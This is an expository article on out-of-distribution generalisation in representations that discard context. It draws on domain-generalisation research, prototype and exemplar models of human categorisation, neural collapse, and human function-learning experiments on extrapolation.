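# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned representations that discard context

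## What a representation keeps, what it discards, and what counts as unseen

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a learner to answer correctly for inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. Classical machine-learning theory offers little help with this because its guarantees assume that training examples and later examples come from the same distribution. That assumption often fails in practice, as when a network trained to spot tumours in tissue images from three hospitals is used in a fourth. One proposal is that a learner copes with such changes by keeping a concept and discarding the context in which it learned the concept. Psychologists made this proposal about people and animals, and machine-learning researchers have since built it into training methods. Whether it works depends on exactly what the learner discards and what is new.

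### Squares, circles and colours

Suppose a neural network has to name the shape in pictures of squares and circles, some red and some blue. One part of the network, the encoder, turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, the vector $z = h(x)$. This vector is the representation. Another part, the readout, turns $z$ into the answer $f(z)$, "square" or "circle". *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) divides networks this way, with the output of the last hidden layer as the representation and a single linear layer as the readout.

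Shape is the intended feature here, meaning the property that should determine the answer. Colour is context, a condition under which a shape appears but which does not define the shape. In other tasks, the context might be the background of a photograph, the writer of a digit or the format of a prompt. Machine-learning researchers call data gathered under one such condition an environment or a domain, and formally treat it as a joint probability distribution over inputs and answers. The red pictures and their labels form one environment, and the blue pictures and their labels form another.

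Ordinary training does not determine which features a network should use. Suppose a network is trained to tell squares from circles, and every training picture is red. The rule "say square for squares" fits the data perfectly, and so does "say square for red squares and blue circles", but the two rules give opposite answers for every blue picture. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) constructs the same problem with photographs of cats and dogs whose top-left pixel is always red in training, and traces it to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue thereafter, so every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. Aaronson and colleagues answer that a learner should prefer rules that use few features, and the colour-free rule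 uses one feature where its rival uses two. Goodman's reply to this kind of answer was that green would be the complicated notion for someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". A preference for ignoring colour must therefore have a source, such as varied data, the training method or the way the network represents its inputs.

### Abstraction as selective discarding

Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, describes what it means in psychology to drop context. In his simplest case, a pigeon gets food for pecking a red key and none for pecking a yellow one. Afterwards it also pecks at shades it has never seen, more often the closer they are to the rewarded red. On Hampton's account, the pigeon has stored which dimension matters (the key's colour, not its size or shape), which values on that dimension predict food, and how widely the rewarded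 values range. It has either stored nothing else or separated the rest from the information that guides its action. Abstraction in this sense means forming a representation that keeps what a set of cases share and discards or separates the rest. For the pigeon, colour is the intended feature and shape is context, but a different task could reverse these roles.

Hampton notes that discarding detail lets a learner process information quickly and without distraction, but that the learner then lacks details that may matter when the task or situation changes. A witness who remembers only that the bank robbers left in some kind of car has a more abstract memory than one who remembers a rusty red station wagon with a broken tail-light, but it is less useful to the police. People seem to reduce this problem by filling details back in. In an experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that Hampton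 reports, people confirmed that a basketball is round faster than they confirmed that it floats, but the difference disappeared after a sentence in which someone threw the ball into a pool. They already knew that basketballs float and could draw on that knowledge when it became relevant, but a network whose encoder has deleted a feature cannot fill it back in this way.

John Wentworth has developed the "natural abstractions" view that useful concepts discard most of the information in a system and that many different learners will keep roughly the same remainder. For example, they would keep the speed and temperature of a turning gear but not the motion of its individual atoms. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee one agent can express its concept in terms of another's, provided the two make the same predictions about what they observe. Whether trained networks form such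 concepts remains an empirical question.

### Four ways of being free of context

We can write each picture as two numbers. The first is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for blue. A red square is (1, 1) and a blue square is (1, −1).

A learner can average over examples. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The mean of equally many red and blue squares is then (1, 0), because the colours cancel out. Psychologists call such a summary a prototype, while rival theories hold that people remember individual members of a category, or exemplars. Hampton points out that a network with a narrow hidden layer behaves more like a prototype model, because it has too few units to give each example its own pattern and must merge them. But averaging cancels out a feature only if it varies evenly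 within the category. If nine squares in ten are red and nine circles in ten are blue, the averages are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). A blue square is then 1.8 from the average square and about 2.01 from the average circle. Assigning it to the nearer average still classifies it correctly, but if an encoder stretched the colour axis by 12 per cent, it would be classified as a circle.

Deletion is stricter, because the encoder must return the same vector for every square, whatever its colour. Engineers try to achieve this by training a network to give altered copies of a picture the same representation. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that the more strongly training altered the colours, the less colour information the representation retained.

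The encoder can keep colour on a separate axis instead of deleting it, as the pair (1, 1) already does, while the readout uses only the shape axis. The representation then still contains the context, but the answer does not depend on it. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar network with several representation spaces, each of which responds to only one kind of alteration. Combining these spaces with one that responds to none gave the best results across the tasks tested.

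A learner can also keep only relations between items. Given two figures, for example, it might record only whether their shapes match. Two triangles then get the same representation as two squares, even if the learner has never encountered a triangle, as long as it can detect that the triangles match. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) used a normalisation technique that encourages networks to represent such relations, and reported a significant improvement on visual analogies outside the training range. However, a learner that has kept only whether two shapes match cannot later identify what the shapes were.

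### Three kinds of unseen setting

Researchers use "out of distribution" for different kinds of novelty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some reserve the term for classes absent from training, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, instead distinguishes unfamiliar inputs under an unchanged rule, such as a lion on a city block, from domains in which the mapping from inputs to answers changes, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify cartoons. For a learner that discards context, it helps to ask which value, or combination of values, was missing from its training.

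The context itself may be new. After red and blue shapes, the network meets a green one.

An input can also be unseen because it combines familiar values in a new way. Suppose the training data contains red squares, red circles and blue circles, and the model is then given a blue square. This is difficult because every blue shape in training was a circle. Such a link between a context feature and the answer, which holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation. New combinations are hard to avoid because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each feature. For example, four kinds of weather, three times of day and five road types would make sixty. *OT-Drive* (2026), on vehicles that must find drivable ground off-road, describes scenes by these three features and assumes that training covers only a small subset of the possible combinations.

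A value may also lie outside the trained range, as when a network trained on squares with sides of 2 to 5 centimetres is given one with sides of 10. Handling such an input is called extrapolation. Interpolation is handling a value inside the range that was left out of training, such as 3 centimetres. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tested new combinations, interpolation and extrapolation separately, and found large drops in performance on all three compared with a random split of the same data.

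Discarding colour is a promising way to handle the green square and the blue one, but it doesn't help with the large square if the correct answer depends on size.

### Four conditions for transfer

The case for discarding context rests on an argument with four premises. Let $C$ be the intended feature, $X$ the input and $Y$ the answer. A network that bases its answer on $C$ alone should do about as well in a new setting as in training if the following hold:

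- Retention: $C$ holds what the answer needs. Given $C$, the rest of the picture adds no information about the answer, or $I(X; Y \mid C) = 0$, where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.
- Stability: the relation of $C$ to the answer is the same as in training, or $P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid C) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid C)$.
- Encoding: the encoder still recovers $C$ from the new inputs.
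- Coverage: the readout trained on the values of $C$ that it now meets.

When all four premises hold, the readout receives a familiar value from the encoder, that value means what it meant before, and nothing else in the picture is relevant to the answer. Colour can then change in any way without changing the answer. Each premise can fail while the other three hold.

Retention can fail on its own. If the task is to press a button for red squares only, and half of all squares are red both in training and afterwards, a network that has discarded colour can only guess at squares. This happens even though shape keeps its relation to the answer (a square calls for the button half the time), the encoder recovers shape, and the readout has learned both shapes. Xiao and colleagues give the practical example of telling red cars from yellow ones, where features that ignore colour can work poorly. The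 loss may stay hidden for a long time. If every training square was red, the network needed only shape, and the loss of colour shows only when the first blue square appears. The relation of shape to answer has then shifted as well, so retention and stability fail together.

Only stability fails when a network has learned to put squares in the left bin and circles in the right, and a new workshop swaps the bins. The network still recognises every shape but puts each one in the wrong bin.

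Encoding can fail if, for example, an encoder has learned to find shapes only in the red and blue channels of a picture. A pure green square on a black page leaves both channels empty, so the encoder returns the same vector as it would for a blank black page. The shape would have been enough to determine the answer, but it never reaches the readout.

An example where coverage fails needs a feature with more than two values. Suppose the question is whether a figure has corners, and the number of corners $C$ was always 0 or 4 in training. Given a hexagon, the encoder correctly outputs 6 and the correct answer is "yes", but training never determined how the readout responds to 6. A readout that learned to answer "yes" to anything above 2 will be right, while one that learned to answer "yes" only to 4 will be wrong. The premises are therefore sufficient for transfer but not strictly necessary,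 because a network can transfer correctly by luck when one of them fails.

All these failures produce wrong answers, so they look alike in a trained network. Galstyan and colleagues tell them apart by comparing several readouts on the same encoder. They first measure the network's error in its training domains. Next they fit the best possible readout to the new domains alone, then the best single readout to the old and new domains together. Finally, they test the network's own readout on the new domains. If the error jumps with the readout fitted to the new domains alone, the encoder has lost information needed there. If it jumps only with the network's own readout, a single readout could have worked in both old and new domains, but training did not find it.

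Galstyan and colleagues analysed the sources of error on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. For the better models, the largest source of error on unseen hospitals was the encoder's loss of information. They then froze an encoder pretrained on general photographs, whose representations still differed by hospital, and trained only the readout. The error on the test hospital was 0.077, against 0.287 for a network trained from scratch. The two encoders also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding context, and Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear.

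Coverage also has an exact version. Aaronson and colleagues consider rules that use at most $k$ of $n$ available features, and assume that one true rule of this kind labels both settings, which grants retention and stability from the start. They prove that about

$$m \approx \frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon}$$

training examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how rich the class of rules is, and $k \log n$ is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter. With high probability, any such rule that fits all the examples then errs at a rate of at most $\epsilon$ in every new setting where the relevant features have the same distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily. The relevant features include those that the learned rule uses as well as those that the true rule uses. A network that relies on colour without need must go on meeting familiar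 colours. This is the best formal reason for discarding context: it shortens the list of features on which the old and new settings have to agree.

When the training data only partly overlaps with the new data, learning takes more examples. If a shape makes up 1 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the new data, a rule that gets only that shape wrong is nearly perfect in training but fails half the time on the new data. In this case, the bound of Aaronson and colleagues requires at least fifty times as many examples. They extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, even when each direction mixes many coordinates, which fits the case where shape and colour lie on separate axes. The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training will lead a network to a rule that uses so little of the input.

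### Two meanings of invariance

Let $Z$ be the representation and $E$ the context. Researchers call $Z$ invariant when something about it stays the same as $E$ changes, but they use the term in two senses.

Invariance of distribution means that $P(Z \mid E = e)$ is the same for every context $e$, or equivalently that $I(Z; E) = 0$. The representation then carries no information about the context, so nobody could tell from the vector whether the square was red or blue. Galstyan and colleagues define domain invariance this way, as do Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) for two domains in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

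Under invariance of relation, the answer depends on the representation in the same way in every context: $P(Y \mid Z, E = e) = P(Y \mid Z)$ for every $e$. The vector may reveal the colour, but interpreting the vector doesn't require knowing the colour. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes this as the standard premise of invariant prediction. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) uses a related definition, which requires a single readout to be optimal in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that aims to satisfy this definition.

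A representation can satisfy invariance of relation without satisfying invariance of distribution. Suppose 90 per cent of the red shapes are squares but only 10 per cent of the blue ones. An encoder that reports only shape, and does so perfectly, satisfies invariance of relation, yet its output still carries a good deal of information about colour, since "square" makes red more likely. Forcing the two distributions to match would make the network output "square" equally often for red and blue pictures. Whatever that frequency, its error rates on the two colours would add up to at least 80 per cent. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) makes the general point that matching distributions goes wrong when environments differ in their proportions of labels, and Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the combined error in such cases.

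Removing the difference between domains can also destroy a rule that worked in both, as Zhao and colleagues show with an example on the number line. In the first domain, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. In the second, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both domains. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the inputs from the first domain and subtracts 1 from those in the second. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distributions match perfectly, but the correct answer is 1 above ½ in the first domain and 1 below ½ in the second. Any readout is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one of the domains, and its two error rates always add up to 100 per cent.

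A representation can be useless even if it carries no information about the context and its relation to the answer is the same in every context. Zhao and colleagues mention an encoder that returns the same vector for every input. This vector carries no information about the context, and its relation to the answer is constant if all contexts have the same proportions of answers, but it doesn't help predict the answer. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) similarly notes that a model which answers at random does so in every environment, and so satisfies the requirement of an invariant relation.

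A network whose representation keeps no trace of context also cannot detect that an input comes from an unfamiliar domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single domain produces such a representation. If all training pictures are X-rays, knowing that a picture is an X-ray does not help to name the disease, so under idealised conditions a network that compresses its input as far as the task allows will discard that information entirely. Real networks compress less, but they still show the effect. Models trained on medical images had a false-positive rate (lower is better) of 53 per cent when they had to flag handwritten digits as foreign. A pretrained network without further training had a rate of 0.9 per cent on images from foreign domains, but 79.7 per cent on unfamiliar classes within the domain. Yang and colleagues therefore use one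 representation to detect foreign domains and another to detect unfamiliar classes.

Invariance of relation avoids that drawback, but the relation must also hold in unseen contexts. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) states that, without further assumptions, no one can verify from the training environments that a relation holds in all environments. Some researchers model the context instead. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) combines a representation shared across environments with a model of how the environment affects the answer, then averages over environments. It reports better results than invariance-seeking methods on a range of tasks with unseen environments.

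## Dot patterns: averages against remembered examples

Psychologists have tested for decades whether people learn categories by averaging their members. The classic experiment comes from *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968) by Michael Posner and Steven Keele. The experimenter places nine dots at random on a grid to make the prototype of a category, then creates members of the category by moving each dot at random. A statistical rule sets how far the dots tend to move. Distortion is measured in bits, which express how hard it is to predict where a dot will land. Predicting this at 5 bits is as hard as predicting a choice among 32 equally likely positions, and at 7.7 bits the number of positions rises to about 208. Like colour for the squares and circles, the random shifts cancel out when enough patterns are averaged. People learn to sort the distorted patterns but do not see the prototypes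 until the test.

Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the third of the 1968 experiments. People learned three categories from four patterns each, all at 7.7 bits, and made 37.5 errors on average before reaching the learning criterion. They then classified the practised patterns, new patterns and the prototypes. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the prototypes and the practised patterns. They did worse on new patterns at 5 bits, and worse still on those at 7.7 bits.

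Hu and Nosofsky ran a similar task in 2022 with 89 students and three categories, so guessing would give 33 per cent. Gorman (2024) tabulates their results in *Combined Experiments*. Students who practised the same fifteen patterns throughout training later scored 91 per cent on both those patterns and the unseen prototypes. On new patterns they scored 88 per cent at low distortion, 82 at medium and 73 at high. Another group never saw the same pattern twice during training and did better on the prototypes (91 per cent) than on patterns it had seen before (84 per cent).

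Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, mention a further finding that suggests people store an average. Over several days, people forget the practised patterns more than they forget the prototype. This could be because they store both the individual patterns and an average, and the individual memories fade faster. In their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reprints with a version of the task, Posner and Keele concluded that people abstract the prototype very efficiently from stored patterns, but left open whether people do so while learning or only when the prototype first appears. If it happens only at the test, people must have kept the individual patterns until then.

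### Storing the examples instead

Medin and Schaffer argued that people could produce these results without using an average. In their context theory, a new item retrieves memories of similar items, and the person answers with the category of those memories. The learner in this theory keeps context, which means everything present with a cue, including the other features of the same item. For a blue circle, blue is part of the circle's context, so a later change of colour makes the memory harder to retrieve.

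Its central rule is that similarities multiply. Each feature on which two items differ reduces their similarity by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller for more noticeable differences. Suppose four features can each be 1 or 0, category A contains 1110 and 1010, and category B contains 0001 and 1100. If all features count equally, a new item 1101 has similarities $s^2$ and $s^3$ to the members of A, and $s^2$ and $s$ to those of B. The probability of answering B is B's share of the total:

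$$P(B) = \frac{s + s^2}{s + 2s^2 + s^3} = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

With $s = 0.25$, this is 0.8.

Multiplying similarities across features leads to a prediction that separates the context theory from prototype theory. Suppose one pattern differs from a member of its category on one feature and from another member on three, while a second pattern differs from each of two members on two features. Both have four mismatches in total, so they are equivalent under a theory that adds up the evidence from each feature. Under the context theory, the first has a summed similarity of $s + s^3$ and the second only $2s^2$. The difference is $s(1-s)^2$, which is always positive, so the pattern with one very close neighbour has the advantage. Medin and Schaffer compared the two kinds of theory in four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, and the context theory consistently gave the better account.

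The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary continuously. In one common form of his generalised context model (1986), the similarity of an item $y$ to category A is a sum over all remembered members $x$:

$$S(y, A) = \sum_{x \in A} e^{-\beta\, d(y, x)}, \qquad d(y, x) = \Big[\sum_k w_k\, |y_k - x_k|^r\Big]^{1/r}$$

The probability of answering A is again $S(y, A)$ divided by the sum of the similarities to all categories. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the attention weights $w_k$, which sum to 1, set how much each feature counts. When $r = 1$, the distance is a weighted sum over features, so the similarity to each example is a product with one factor per feature, which is Medin and Schaffer's rule. A prototype model uses the same equations but replaces the sum over the members of A with a single term, $e^{-\beta\, d(y,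 \mu_A)}$, where $\mu_A$ is the average of those members.

The attention weights let a learner ignore context without forgetting it. In the earlier case, nine squares in ten are red and nine circles in ten are blue. With shape and colour coded as ±1, $\beta = 2$ and $r = 1$, the exemplar model classifies a blue square as a square with probability 0.64 if both features have equal weight, and 0.98 if shape has all the weight. The model still stores all twenty examples with their colours, and a later task that depends on colour could shift the weights back.

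### Where the two models disagree

Suppose items vary only in position on a line. Category A has members at 0 and 10, category B has members at 6 and 8, and the similarity between two items is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Each category's prototype is the average of its members, which is 5 for A and 7 for B.

A new item appears at 5. It coincides with the prototype of A and is 2 away from that of B, so the prototype model chooses A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. But the item is 5 away from both remembered members of A and only 1 and 3 away from those of B. The exemplar model therefore compares

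$$S(5, A) = e^{-5} + e^{-5} \approx 0.013, \qquad S(5, B) = e^{-1} + e^{-3} \approx 0.418$$

and chooses B with probability 0.97. At 14 the models disagree in the opposite direction. The prototype of B is closer, at a distance of 7 against 9, so the prototype model chooses B. The nearest remembered item is the member of A at 10, and the exemplar model chooses A with probability 0.87. Since 14 also lies outside the trained range, nothing in training settles which answer is right, a difficulty that returns in function learning, where people predict a quantity instead of naming a category.

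The two models agree at 7, the unseen prototype of B, and this agreement matters more for the dot patterns. The exemplar model assigns 7 to B with probability 0.94, because there is a stored member of B on each side of 7. It assigns the stored member at 8 to B with probability only 0.89, because 8 is closer than 7 is to the member of A at 10. A learner that has never computed an average can therefore classify the average better than an item it remembers.

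Forgetting fits the exemplar model too. If a person forgets the item at 8, the probability of assigning 8 to B falls from 0.89 to 0.50, because the nearest remaining items in the two categories are equally far from 8. The probability for 7 falls only from 0.94 to 0.88. So the slower forgetting of prototypes does not require a separate, longer-lasting memory of the average.

Good performance on new members of a category, or on its unseen prototype, therefore does not show that a learner has discarded the details of its examples. Researchers need to test items for which the prototype and exemplar models predict different answers, or fit both models to the whole pattern of a person's answers. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* took the second approach with 71 people who had learned to remember particular animals paired with particular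 scenes. The researchers had expected this training to favour exemplars, but the prototype model fitted 41 people best and the exemplar model only 14. Both models fitted one person about equally well, and neither fitted the remaining 15 reliably above chance. These fits show how people's answers depend on similarity, but people who answer as the prototype model predicts may still remember the individual scenes.

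### Does varied training help?

Posner and Keele also claimed that people who learn more varied patterns become better at classifying highly distorted new ones. This would strongly support using variety to make learners discard what varies. However, people in such studies often practised until they reached a set level of performance, so those with harder patterns practised more.

Hu and Nosofsky removed this difference in *High-variability training does not enhance generalization in the prototype-distortion paradigm* (2024). They gave 304 students 270 training trials each, with a new pattern on every trial. Different groups trained on patterns with low, medium or high distortion, or on an equal mixture of the three. These are the percentages correct in the test, as Gorman tabulates them:

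| Training patterns | Old patterns | Unseen prototypes | New, low distortion | New, medium distortion | New, high distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low distortion | 86 | 93 | 87 | 77 | 64 |
| Medium distortion | 70 | 79 | 75 | 69 | 63 |
| Mixed | 70 | 81 | 76 | 70 | 59 |
| High distortion | 53 | 64 | 64 | 59 | 51 |

Students who trained on highly distorted patterns did worst on every type of test item, including new highly distorted patterns. Students who trained only on mildly distorted patterns scored 13 points higher on those new patterns. In an unpublished pilot study, 146 students saw 27 patterns repeatedly. Those trained on mild distortions again did better on new highly distorted patterns, scoring 53 per cent against 40 per cent for those trained on high distortions.

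The table also suggests why. The high-distortion group got only 53 per cent of its old patterns right and 51 per cent of new ones, so what these students had learned carried over almost completely, but they had learned much less than the low-distortion group. The low-distortion group scored 22 points lower on new high distortions than on old patterns, but its score on old patterns was far higher. With more practice the high-distortion group might have caught up, which would reconcile these results with the 1968 claim. Hu and Nosofsky suggest that variability could still help people learn categories with a more complex structure.

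A basic exemplar model reproduced the main pattern, and so did prototype models once their parameters could differ between training groups. These results therefore don't show whether learners store averages or remember examples either.

Variety can help when it affects something that does not define the category. Pelzl (2025), in *High variability orthographic training*, taught 24 Chinese characters to 190 people who knew no Chinese. One group saw each character in a single typeface and the other in three, with the same number of presentations. When later asked to pick out the characters from similar-looking ones, people trained on one typeface responded faster in that typeface but much more slowly in a new one. Training on three typefaces carried over better. A change of typeface alters the thickness and ornament of a character's strokes but not its identity, while a strong distortion of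 a dot pattern also damages the arrangement that people are trying to learn. This may explain why variety helped with the characters but not with the dot patterns, although the two experiments also differ in their materials and in how they measured success.

### Prototypes and examples in deep networks

Van Maldegem and colleagues gave the 1968 task to three image-recognition networks, AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, already trained to classify photographs. Each network trained on three categories of dot patterns until it had classified all twelve training patterns correctly in two consecutive passes. AlexNet made 34.72 errors during this training, close to the human 37.5, but DenseNet made only 9.59 and ResNet 6.52. In all three networks, accuracy on old patterns differed significantly from accuracy on the prototypes, so none reproduced the human result. But AlexNet and DenseNet classified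 prototypes better than new distortions, which Van Maldegem and colleagues interpret as a possible weak bias towards prototypes. A learner that relies on examples could have the same bias, as the worked example showed.

Networks can also supply the representations that psychological models use. In most experiments on categories, researchers describe simple stimuli by a few features they choose themselves, but this is hardly possible for photographs. For *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (2020), Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They turned each photograph into a vector in five ways, from raw pixels to the last-layer representations of AlexNet and a DenseNet. They tested how well prototype and exemplar models predicted the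 full distribution of people's answers, including how often people confused a cat with a dog.

The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice of model. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well from the representations of networks trained to name objects, and poorly from pixels, hand-designed features or a network trained without labels. The best prototype models did about as well as the exemplar models, even though they compared each photograph with one average per category instead of 1,000 members. They also correctly predicted people's second most common answer 2 per cent more often than the exemplar model. A 2019 preprint by the same researchers, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, claimed that prototypes outperform exemplars, but the published article claims only that the two perform comparably. The successful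 prototype models could stretch or shrink each axis of the representation to fit human answers, and the classic version, which measures only distance to the average, did less well.

One reason why prototypes do well here is geometric. An item is closer to the average $\mu_A$ than to $\mu_B$ when

$$2(\mu_A - \mu_B) \cdot y > |\mu_A|^2 - |\mu_B|^2$$

so the boundary between the categories is a point on a line, a straight line in a plane, or a flat surface in more dimensions. In the worked example it lies at 6, which puts the member of A at 10 on the wrong side. An exemplar model can instead draw a boundary around each cluster. In simulations by Battleday and colleagues with complex categories, this gave exemplar models a growing advantage as training examples were added in few dimensions. In many dimensions, where there are more ways to separate the same categories with a flat boundary, the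 two models did equally well given enough examples. Most laboratory experiments used few dimensions, which may be why they favoured exemplars.

The networks' training could also favour prototype models, because their last layer separates categories with flat boundaries and the encoder learns to produce categories that such boundaries can separate. Battleday and colleagues raise this concern, but point out that prototype models also matched exemplar models on pixels and hand-designed features, which were not trained for flat boundaries. However, neither model predicted people well there. The experiment therefore shows that an average can summarise a category well in a suitable representation, but not that people store only the average.

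Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, trained the encoder together with each kind of readout. Their networks represented a category by one learned centre, by several, or by as many centres as there were training images. Training could move the centres, so those in the last version were only substitutes for remembered images. In one architecture, average accuracy ranged only from 92.1 to 92.5 per cent across the versions. But the error in predicting the spread of human answers was 0.55 with one centre, 0.45 with several and 0.57 with the full number, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary network. In the other architecture, the versions with one centre and with several tied at 0.72. A representation with a few clusters per category thus seems to fit people's uncertainty at least as well as one with a single centre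 or one with a centre for every image.

### When classes collapse onto their averages

Ordinary training can turn a network into a prototype model. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on their training images. The last-layer vectors of each class then collapsed towards their class mean, and the class means spread out evenly around their common centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from that centre, approaches $-1/(K-1)$. The means therefore point in opposite directions when there are two classes and lie 120 degrees apart when there are three. The readout weights aligned with the means, and the network's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

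Under complete collapse, the exemplar and prototype models give the same answers if all classes have the same size. When all $n$ members of a class have the same vector $m$, the summed similarity of an item $y$ to them is $n e^{-\beta\, d(y, m)}$, and with equal class sizes $n$ cancels out of the probabilities. In the worked example, an encoder could send 0 and 10 to one point and 6 and 8 to another. Both models would then classify all four training items correctly, and their answers for 5 and 14 would depend on where the encoder sends those two items.

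If a network trained on squares and circles collapsed completely, every square in the training pictures would have the same vector, so the representation would lose their colour. This may not happen with new pictures. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images. In some of their experiments, longer training also made the last-layer representation less useful for a different task. This is another example of the retention problem, since the new task may depend on differences within a class.

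Collapse can nevertheless help a network detect unfamiliar inputs. If familiar images occupy only the few directions that separate the class means, a vector that points elsewhere stands out. Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *NECO*, a detector that measures how much of a vector's length lies within the main directions of the training data. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but transferred less well to new data. They therefore trained networks to limit collapse in the encoder, which they used for transfer, and to enforce collapse in an additional layer after it, which they used for detection.

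Detection still depends on whether the encoder captures what is unusual about an input, and Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of their medical networks to encoders that did not. If an encoder maps a foreign image to the same vector as a familiar class, the two cannot be told apart, however tight the clusters are.

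## Bar lengths: predicting beyond the trained range

In the dot-pattern experiments, people chose among a few categories, so they had already practised every correct answer. When the answer is a quantity, a new input can require an answer the learner has never given. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, called extrapolation the essential condition for abstraction. A learner who has only memorised pairs of inputs and answers can do well on new inputs between the old ones, and may not need to abstract anything until an input falls outside the trained range.

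Their task used bar lengths. Length is the intended feature, and the display contains little else that a learner could usefully discard. Length determines the answer, its relation to the answer stays the same in the test, and people can read long bars as easily as short ones. Retention, stability and encoding therefore hold, and only coverage fails.

### What people did with longer and shorter bars

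In the first experiment, 108 students learned how an unknown substance affects arousal. On each trial, a bar on a scale from 0 to 100 showed the amount of the substance. The student drew a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and then saw the correct length. In all 200 training trials, the amount lay between 30 and 70. For a third of the students, arousal followed a straight line, $y = 2.2x + 30$. For another third, it followed an exponential curve that rises more and more slowly. For the rest, it followed a parabola, $y = 210 - (x - 50)^2/12$, which peaks in the middle of the trained range. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback: 15 for new amounts inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

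By the end of training, the students missed the correct value by 2.4 units on average, and for new amounts inside the range they missed by only 3.2. Outside the range, their answers went far beyond those they had practised and followed the general shape of each function, but on both sides they were too low for the straight line and too high for the exponential curve and the parabola. The number of different amounts in training (8, 20 or 50) made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, 24 students learning a parabola were told only to learn each pair, with no hint that the pairs were related, and they extrapolated in nearly the same way.

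Individuals differed widely around these averages. Of the 36 students who learned the parabola in the first experiment, 29 extrapolated on both sides, five only on the low side and two not at all. Those two kept giving answers from training, although their performance during training had not set them apart. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a later experiment by McDaniel and colleagues with a V-shaped function, in which everyone could interpolate but only some could extrapolate. According to *Function estimation*, the tendency to extrapolate seems to be a stable trait that also predicts whether a person relies on rules or on remembered examples when learning categories.

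### Three answers for a bar of 90

Suppose a student who has learned the parabola sees a bar of length 90. The correct answer is

$$210 - \frac{(90 - 50)^2}{12} \approx 77$$

The nearest trained input is 70, so a student who copies the nearest example gives its correct answer, about 177. Another student might notice how fast the answers were falling at the edge of the range and extend that trend. The slope of the parabola at 70 is $-2(70 - 50)/12$, or about −3.33, so extending it 20 units to 90 gives $177 - 67 = 110$. This is 33 too high, compared with 100 too high for copying.

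The students' average answers look most like the extended slope. At the shortest and longest test bars, with lengths of 1 and 99, the parabola gives about 10 and the extended slope about 80. The 29 students who extrapolated on both sides averaged 62.6 at the low end and 81.0 at the high end. Extending the slope also explains why people guessed too high for both curves, because each curve bends downwards and so lies below its tangent lines. But an average can combine different strategies, and at least some students followed the parabola very closely.

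DeLosh and colleagues compared four models with these results. They set each model's parameters from the last 50 training trials and predicted the test answers without further adjustment. One model, which learned the coefficients of a polynomial, reproduced the line and the parabola perfectly outside the range, unlike people. A second rule-based model, which used logarithms, made errors, but often in the wrong direction. The predictions of a purely associative model, an extension of the exemplar models of category learning, hardly left the range of trained answers, even when the researchers made it generalise so broadly that it no longer fitted the training data.

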